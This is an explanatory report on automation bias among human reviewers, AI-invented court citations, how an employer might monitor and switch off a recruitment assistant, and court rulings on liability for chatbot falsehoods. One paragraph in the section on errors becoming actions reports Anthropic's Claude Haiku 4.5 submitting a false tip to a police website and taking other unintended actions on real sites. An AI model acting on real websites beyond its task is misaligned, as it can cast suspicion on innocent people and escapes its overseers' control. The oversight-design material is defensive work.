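People also miss errors they could have caught. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot before giving a final answer. Some participants got a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one no more often.

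The questions were hard enough that people who answered them alone in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. A recruiter who has the application open is in a stronger position. But if she reviews an answer about visa rules from memory, she is much like those participants, and in most offices nobody tells reviewers which of their approvals were mistakes.

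Experienced reviewers are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than inexperienced ones, but still often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A product on sale should be wrong less often than that, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

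AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. They almost stopped declining when they had AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right and felt more confident. Much of the effect remained when they were paid small amounts for accuracy. An "unsure" button on the recruiter's screen will therefore achieve little by itself.

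Reviewers can adopt a model's bias too. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This suggests that employers can't count on a recruiter's final say to correct a biased score.

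### Whether explanations, citations or warnings help

Showing reviewers more of the model's reasoning, a popular remedy for over-reliance, has a poor record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing the display affected how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. With one display, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice.

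The same experiment shows that review can reduce accuracy. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right in at most 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%. They would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. An employer who counts only the errors that reviewers catch, and not the correct answers they override, would not notice this loss.

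Citations help people use good advice, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the wrong answer. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may just have been more plausible.

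All the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, so making an independent judgement first does not fully protect against its errors. It may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step. Two earlier experiments, whose designs are tabulated in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), had more encouraging results. In a 2021 experiment on food choices, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think first, for example by deciding before the advice appeared, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants disliked it. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases, like a confidence threshold, only help if the system is unsure more often when it is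 wrong than when it is right. A permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes is probably less effective, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

### Invented court citations

Lawyers have strong reasons to check their work, since an opponent will read it looking for mistakes. Some file invented cases anyway.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by an injured airline passenger. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to write a filing that cited several nonexistent cases. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers relied on ChatGPT, which had invented the cases, to confirm that they were real, and submitted texts it had generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

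Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has since compiled a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

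He may be right about the scale. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT. But they found it very hard to tell AI-fabricated citations from human errors across so many filings, so a modest rise could be hidden among ordinary mistakes.

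Sanctions have not ended the problem, partly because they fall on people who are hard to deter. Langham (2026) counted 668 American cases in about the first seven months of 2026. In 405 of them, people were representing themselves and so had no licence to lose. As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) explain in *Who Checks the Citations?*, many of these people don't know that AI can invent a case, and they lack access to the commercial databases that would expose one. Langham counted only 58 fines in the same period, fewer than one for every ten cases, although courts may still add some. A lawyer who may win the case anyway can also bear a $1,000 fine, like one described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Some penalties are harsher. One lawyer lost the right to represent his clients in a case and had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs,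 according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Meanwhile, there are more opportunities for error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also found that newer models cite more cases per document. The cases are also more obscure, so they take longer to look up, and lawyers who get caught often say they lacked time.

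Training employees doesn't guarantee that they will check AI outputs properly. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in his brief. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that over 200 of his colleagues had received training, on top of the firm's policy on AI. He had to pay $2,500. Even with the policy and training, he still needed to open the cited decisions and read them.

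### Designing the review

The recruiters who review chat answers already concentrate on the risky fifth. For applications, the riskiest outputs are those that would lead to a rejection, because no later step would correct a mistaken one. A candidate whom the assistant overrates still has to get through an interview.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a system more when its output is hard to verify, so checking has to be easy. The recruiter should see the relevant passage of the handbook or application next to the claim. To help her avoid the physicians' mistake, the software could ask her to highlight the words that support the claim. If the assistant says that the company pays half of childcare costs but the passage says only that it supports working parents, she will find no words that support the claim.

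She also needs time. At six minutes per application, an eight-hour day allows 80 at most.

Planted errors can show how many real errors she misses. Suppose she catches 70 of 100 planted errors, a catch rate $k$ of 0.7, and finds $F = 21$ real errors in the same period. The number of real errors that she missed is then about

$$F \times \frac{1-k}{k} = 21 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 9$$

With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 78%, so she may have missed between 6 and 14 real errors. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The best errors to plant are ones the assistant made in tests, because those a developer invents tend to be too obvious. The employer should tell the recruiters in advance that it plants errors.

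Planted errors also let the employer tell a reviewer soon afterwards what she missed. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback was what allowed participants to stop trusting a bad adviser. If a recruiter approves 99% of the summaries, planted errors can show whether the summaries are excellent or she has stopped reading. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two.

A recruiter could read a random tenth of the original applications and decide whom to invite before she sees a score or summary. At 3,000 applications a year, this takes 30 hours and costs €1,080. It is the only check described here that would find good candidates among those with low scores, and it gives the employer a sample of human decisions that the assistant hasn't influenced.

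### Loosening oversight in stages

A system with a good record may need less review, and the employer can reduce it gradually. Utah took this approach in a pilot it approved in October 2026, which lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

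If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, she can rule out error rates above about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. If she catches only 70% of errors, the limits rise to about 4.3% and 0.9%. These limits may be low enough for acne cream, but not for a drug that kills one patient in 200 when wrongly prescribed.

The recruitment employer could copy the stages, but it should also write down which results would return the system to full review, because a team used to a lighter workload will be reluctant to give it up.

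### Monitoring and alarms

Once recruiters check only a sample, the employer needs more than one way to detect errors. A random sample measures the ordinary error rate. Complaints are better at revealing the rare, expensive errors that a sample misses, because an applicant who lost money will probably complain. The employer should trace every complaint to its cause and make it equally easy to complain in every language. If no complaints arrive in Polish, the complaint form may exist only in English.

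A third check is for changes to the model. Badagi and colleagues advise developers to keep every version of a prompt and rerun a fixed set of test questions continuously. They note that a prompt change that improves nine answers in ten may spoil the tenth. Running the same 500 questions every night would reveal a change in the model's behaviour by morning. The employer still needs fresh samples to find out whether applicants have started asking about something new.

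Suppose graders check 400 random answers a week. At the assistant's normal error rate, here 2%, they will find about 8 errors on average, and if the rate doubles to 4% they will find about 16. Chance moves both numbers up and down, so the employer has to choose how many errors should set off an alarm:

| Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm at 2% | Weeks in which it catches a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
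| 12 errors | 11% | 88% |
| 14 errors | 3% | 73% |
| 16 errors | 1% | 54% |

An alarm set at 14 errors a week goes off falsely once or twice a year and has only about a 7% chance of missing a doubling of the error rate two weeks in a row. With 100 answers a week, the alarm would be much less reliable. Set at 5 errors, it would go off falsely in about 5% of weeks and have only a 37% chance of catching the doubling in a given week.

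The sample costs €480 a week at the recruiters' rates, or about €25,000 a year. On the earlier figures, a doubling from 2% to 4% would cost the company €8,400 a month. The sample pays for itself if, once a year, it helps the company end such a lapse three months sooner than complaints would have. That is plausible but not certain. An employer with a cheaper assistant might sample less and accept finding problems later.

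Adding alarms also produces more false alarms. If the employer sets up ten independent alarms for different languages and subjects, each with a 3% weekly false alarm rate, at least one will go off falsely in about a quarter of weeks, and people will soon learn to ignore them. A sensible response to a first alarm is to grade another 400 answers the same week. The employer can reserve immediate action for errors it can't tolerate even once, such as an invented visa rule.

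### When errors become actions

Reviewing a sample of outputs comes too late for an agent that sends rejections and books interviews, because the agent has already acted. Badagi and colleagues also point out that an agent can reach a correct result by an incorrect route, which may fail next time. An assistant that read another person's file but still rejected the right applicant would pass a check of results alone, so graders also have to check the steps.

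Errors can do more harm when they are detected late. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, one of several unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal use. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026) report that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have been under suspicion for those two months.

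Suppose a fault in the recruitment assistant causes one wrongful rejection a day. If the employer finds it the next morning, it has to apologise to only one applicant and can put that person back on the list. If the fault goes unnoticed for two months, about 60 people will have been wrongly rejected, and other candidates will have filled many of the jobs.

The employer can have the mail server hold each rejection the agent writes for 24 hours, so that a recruiter can still stop it. Interview bookings don't need this delay, because they are easy to cancel. The employer can also cap the number of letters sent per hour, so that a fault at night doesn't reach every applicant by morning. An ordinary program can check each message against the facts, such as whether the calendar contains the interview the agent has just confirmed.

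### Switching off and reporting

Before launch, the employer should decide who may switch the assistant off and what happens next, so that nobody has to work this out while applicants are receiving false answers. For example, the recruiter on duty could stop the chat without asking a manager, and a second alarm in a row could stop it automatically. Applicants would then see a form that goes to a recruiter. The employer can switch off one function and keep the others, so an unexplained gap in scores doesn't require stopping the chat. It should also rehearse the switch to check that the fallback works, because two recruiters couldn't keep up with 10,000 questions a month.

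Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Breaches of these rules matter most for recruitment software, since they can include discrimination. An invented benefit in the separate chat window would not have to be reported under Article 73, because the chat window isn't a high-risk system.

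The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching the function off and keeping an exact copy of the faulty version is therefore safer than fixing the prompt at once.

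A company that only deploys a system must immediately tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident. This employer is both provider and deployer, so it can't wait for anyone else to act. Like the right to an explanation, the duty depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it probably won't bind this employer before December 2027. The GDPR's rule on data breaches already applies. If the search program shows one applicant another's medical history, the employer normally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the data protection authority.

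Both deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem, but an employer gains little by not looking for errors. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch, and undetected errors continue to harm applicants.

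## Who is liable when an output does harm

Some errors will get past every check, and the people they harm may sue. Courts have mostly decided such cases under existing law on defamation, advertising, negligence and discrimination. They ask whose statement it was, whether the defendant took reasonable care, whether anyone relied on the statement, what loss resulted and whether a warning affects liability.

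What a claimant has to prove depends on the remedy they want. Someone who only wants a company to stop repeating a falsehood often doesn't have to prove carelessness or financial loss, while someone who wants compensation usually does. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the rulings so far.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the results, Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary. It began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The AI had linked the publisher and its subsidiary to unrelated companies. None of the cited web pages made that connection, and the first one listed mentioned neither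 the publisher nor its subsidiary.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar overview. On 28 May, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

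German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google relied on this rule, but the court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had answered the question in its own words, organised the material itself and added claims found in no source. People can use the internet without AI summaries, so the court saw no need to give the summaries the same protection as search results. Google could have compared the text with its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue over the invented claims, because the cited websites had never made them.

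Google also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the links. The court answered that people who read only a newspaper's front page may take a self-contained statement there at face value, and that the same applies to an overview. It added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The publishers lost on some points, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. They failed to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and another statement they objected to wasn't in the overviews. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained.

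The ruling is an interim injunction, so the court decided quickly, on provisional evidence, and awarded no damages. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal is known so far.

The court's reasoning is most convincing for claims that the overview invented. If an overview accurately summarised a false accusation from a website, the victim could sue the website, so exempting Google would not leave the victim unprotected. The court's point that Google chose the words and structure would still apply, but an appeal court could reasonably find that insufficient to make Google liable.

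Other German courts had already moved in this direction. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites two rulings from September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could break competition law, but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false. A Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights, which protects reputation, to a claim a chatbot had made up.

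### Chatbots that speak for one company

The employer's chat window has more in common with a case from Hamm, in western Germany. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's directors, two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes. When the question was reworded, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. The doctors had no specialist qualification, and the website had never claimed they did.

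The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify under the law against misleading advertising and won in May 2026. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that it had learned only from correct texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot as a technical tool under Aesthetify's control. As proof of that control, the court cited how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court also held Aesthetify responsible for the firm that built the chatbot.

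The court could forbid the statements without finding Aesthetify careless, but it also said the company should have prevented them. Patients considering cosmetic surgery will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the company should have made sure those answers were correct before launch. The court left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

Aesthetify had to stop the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

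DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares Hamm with an earlier Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained.

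Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada wrote the fare rules and was in a much better position than a grieving customer to check what its chatbot said about them.

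### Two cases that AI companies won

*Walters v. OpenAI* began after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI.

Walters lost on several grounds. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, soon established that the claim was false and never published it, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, and he conceded he had suffered no actual loss. His argument that OpenAI shouldn't have released a model that makes mistakes would have made the company liable whatever precautions it took, which is a stricter standard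 than negligence.

A Chinese user lost for similar reasons before the Hangzhou Internet Court. A chatbot gave him false information about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the chatbot's developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise of its own and that this promise didn't bind the developer. The court required proof of fault and found none, because the developer had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. The user also hadn't shown that the false information caused him any loss.

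These rulings don't directly contradict the German ones, because Walters and the Chinese user sought money and neither could show a loss. Walters might have obtained an order against repeating the accusation under the Munich court's reasoning, since that court didn't ask whether any reader had believed the overview. Moffatt also sought money, but he could use the ticket price to show his loss.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

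ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, partly because the only reader had taken them seriously. The Munich court noted that the overviews contained no warning of unreliability, so a prominent warning might have weakened part of the court's reasoning. But it also held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The Hamm court rejected the idea that customers generally distrust chatbots. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot that customers didn't believe.

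A general warning that answers may be wrong makes most sense for a chatbot that answers questions about anything, because its developer can't check every fact in advance. It is much harder to justify when a company uses a chatbot to answer questions about its own prices or staff. For example, an employer that invites applicants to ask about benefits can hardly argue that they shouldn't have believed the answers.

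A specific notice could work better. Next to any answer about money, the employer could write that only the benefits listed in the written offer apply, and name a recruiter who will confirm them. This may help in court, and it may also prevent the loss because the applicant learns how to check before she turns down another job, though it won't help much if the recruiter never replies.

### When screening software discriminates

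The leading case on biased screening is *Mobley v. Workday* in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than any of the employers.

US discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was such an agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) quotes the central finding that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant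 period.

An agent normally works under someone's control, but Chang argues that the right to control it is enough, even if the employer rarely uses that right. Workday's customers have little control over how its software ranks people, because they can't see how it does so, but they can change the settings, override a rejection, audit the results or end the contract. On this view, a supplier can be liable if its software scores applicants, but not if it only stores their files. This distinction is sensible, though employers' control may be weaker in practice if they don't know which rejections to override.

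In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants from other states. The applicants had alleged that the scores and rejections originated at Workday's California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that, under this ruling, an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination even if the employer that hired it wouldn't be. One applicant alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment, so deducting points for career breaks could also raise a question of disability discrimination.

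Workday still has a serious defence to the age claim. It argues that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't let job applicants sue over neutral practices that disadvantage older people, and two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), the judge refused in July to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, and the two sides were still gathering evidence. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

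The case is good evidence that a supplier can't get a lawsuit dismissed early just by calling its product a tool. Employers are still liable for their own hiring decisions. The employer in the running example built its assistant itself, so it has no screening vendor to share that liability.

### What the new product liability rules change

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country misses that deadline, its courts can't simply apply the directive against a private company, so victims there may temporarily have to rely on the older rules.

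The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later software update under its control, and can't exclude its liability by contract.

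These rules would help a patient injured because a medical chatbot recommended the wrong dose. They do very little for job applicants, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial harm, such as a lost salary, or discrimination by itself.

Courts will also have to decide whether a chatbot's false statements count as defects. According to the directive's introductory notes, information is not a product, so a mistake in an e-book is not a defect. A developer could argue that a wrong dose stated by its chatbot is also only information. Software sold to give medical advice should probably count as defective if its advice is dangerous, but no court has ruled on this under the new directive.

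### Who pays in the end

An applicant can sue the employer without knowing which company supplied the model. The employer can then try to recover its loss from the supplier, but their contract largely determines how much it gets back.

Suppose the employer pays a model supplier €1,500 a month, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a false answer about visas costs the employer €200,000, the employer can recover at most €18,000, even if the model alone caused the error. The supplier may also refuse to pay on the grounds that the employer's prompt or an outdated handbook caused the error, and the employer would need its logs to prove otherwise.

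Duane Morris advises employers to review warranties, indemnities, audit rights and compliance duties in their contracts. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the supplier has tested it for bias. An indemnity is a promise to pay for certain losses, such as the cost of defending a discrimination claim. Audit rights let the employer test the product itself, which may be more useful than an indemnity if the supplier is too small to pay. A large model maker is unlikely to renegotiate its standard terms for one employer. The employer may get better terms from a firm that builds the application around the model, but that firm is also unlikely to get the model maker to change its terms.

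Insurance may not cover the loss. An ordinary business liability policy mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Bad advice usually needs professional liability cover, and discrimination claims need employment practices cover. Insurers can also exclude AI from any of these. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An older policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a chatbot's mistake, but the insurer can add an exclusion at the next renewal. The employer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover a false statement in the chat window and a discriminatory score.

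### The invented benefit in court

Suppose an applicant hears about the invented childcare benefit from the assistant, turns down another offer, and learns only after she starts work that the benefit does not exist.

After Hamm and *Moffatt*, the employer is unlikely to convince a court that the statement wasn't its own, especially if the chat window is called "Anna from the recruitment team". The applicant probably couldn't use the advertising law applied in Hamm, because she was looking for a job, not buying anything. In Germany she could instead rely on the duty of care that parties owe each other while negotiating a contract. If she shows that the employer breached this duty, the employer has to prove that it wasn't at fault.

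That would be difficult if the employer had never tested questions about benefits, since applicants are likely to ask about them. An employer that used approved text and tested it would have a much better defence. But if a manager launched the assistant despite a test report showing that it invented benefits, the applicant's lawyer could use that report against the employer.

She must also show that she relied on the answer. A saved chat and proof that she rejected another job offer the next day would be strong evidence. If a recruiter had corrected the mistake before she signed, her claim would probably fail. If her written offer listed every benefit and didn't include childcare, a court might reduce her compensation because she could have noticed.

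The amount depends on what the court compensates. Suppose the benefit was worth €400 a month and the job she rejected paid €150 a month more than this one. Compensation for relying on the false answer would be €1,800 for the first year, the extra pay she would have earned in the other job. If the court instead enforced the answer as a promise, she would get €4,800 for the same year. If the other job had paid less than this one, she might get nothing for relying on the answer, even though it was just as misleading. Courts are more likely to compensate her for relying on the answer than to enforce it as a promise, because a recruitment chat is rarely the employment contract.

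### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Supporters argue that the victim can't inspect the system to prove carelessness, while the company chose to use it, earns money from it and can insure it. Supporters of fault-based liability reply that even careful developers can't prevent every false statement, so strict liability could end services that do more good than harm.

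The employer's invented figures show that both sides are partly right. In the earlier example, each right answer was worth €1 to an applicant and each undetected error cost applicants €100 on average. The table compares the unchecked assistant with the version that uses approved text for risky questions. Any compensation is assumed to add to the employer's existing losses.

| Per month | Unchecked | With approved text |
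|---|---|---|
| Employer's net value, paying no compensation | €7,400 | €13,128 |
| Applicants' gain from right answers | €9,700 | €9,464 |
| Applicants' loss from errors | €30,000 | €13,600 |
| Combined value to both | −€12,900 | €8,992 |
| Employer's net value if it compensates every error | −€22,600 | −€472 |

Strict liability would make it unprofitable to run the unchecked assistant, which does more harm than good. But it would also make the improved version slightly unprofitable, even though that version is worth almost €9,000 a month to the employer and applicants together. The employer would probably keep the approved texts and stop answering the other questions. A fault-based rule could avoid this if courts treated the unchecked version as careless and the improved one as careful. The applicants misled by the improved version would then bear the whole €13,600.

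Both rules would have less effect in practice than in the table, because few people sue over €100. This makes strict liability less likely to shut down useful services, and the Munich court noted that Google had asserted this danger for AI in search without substantiating it. Fault-based liability, in turn, may deter very little, since proving carelessness can easily cost more than the claim is worth. As a compromise, the EU considered a directive in 2022 that would have kept the fault requirement but made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to a harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

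The case for strict liability is strongest when a company's chatbot describes the company's own prices, staff or benefits. The company knows the facts, can approve the answers in advance and can have the chatbot refuse other questions. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is more reasonable to require proof of fault before awarding damages, provided that a person it defames can still get a court to stop the false claim without proving fault.
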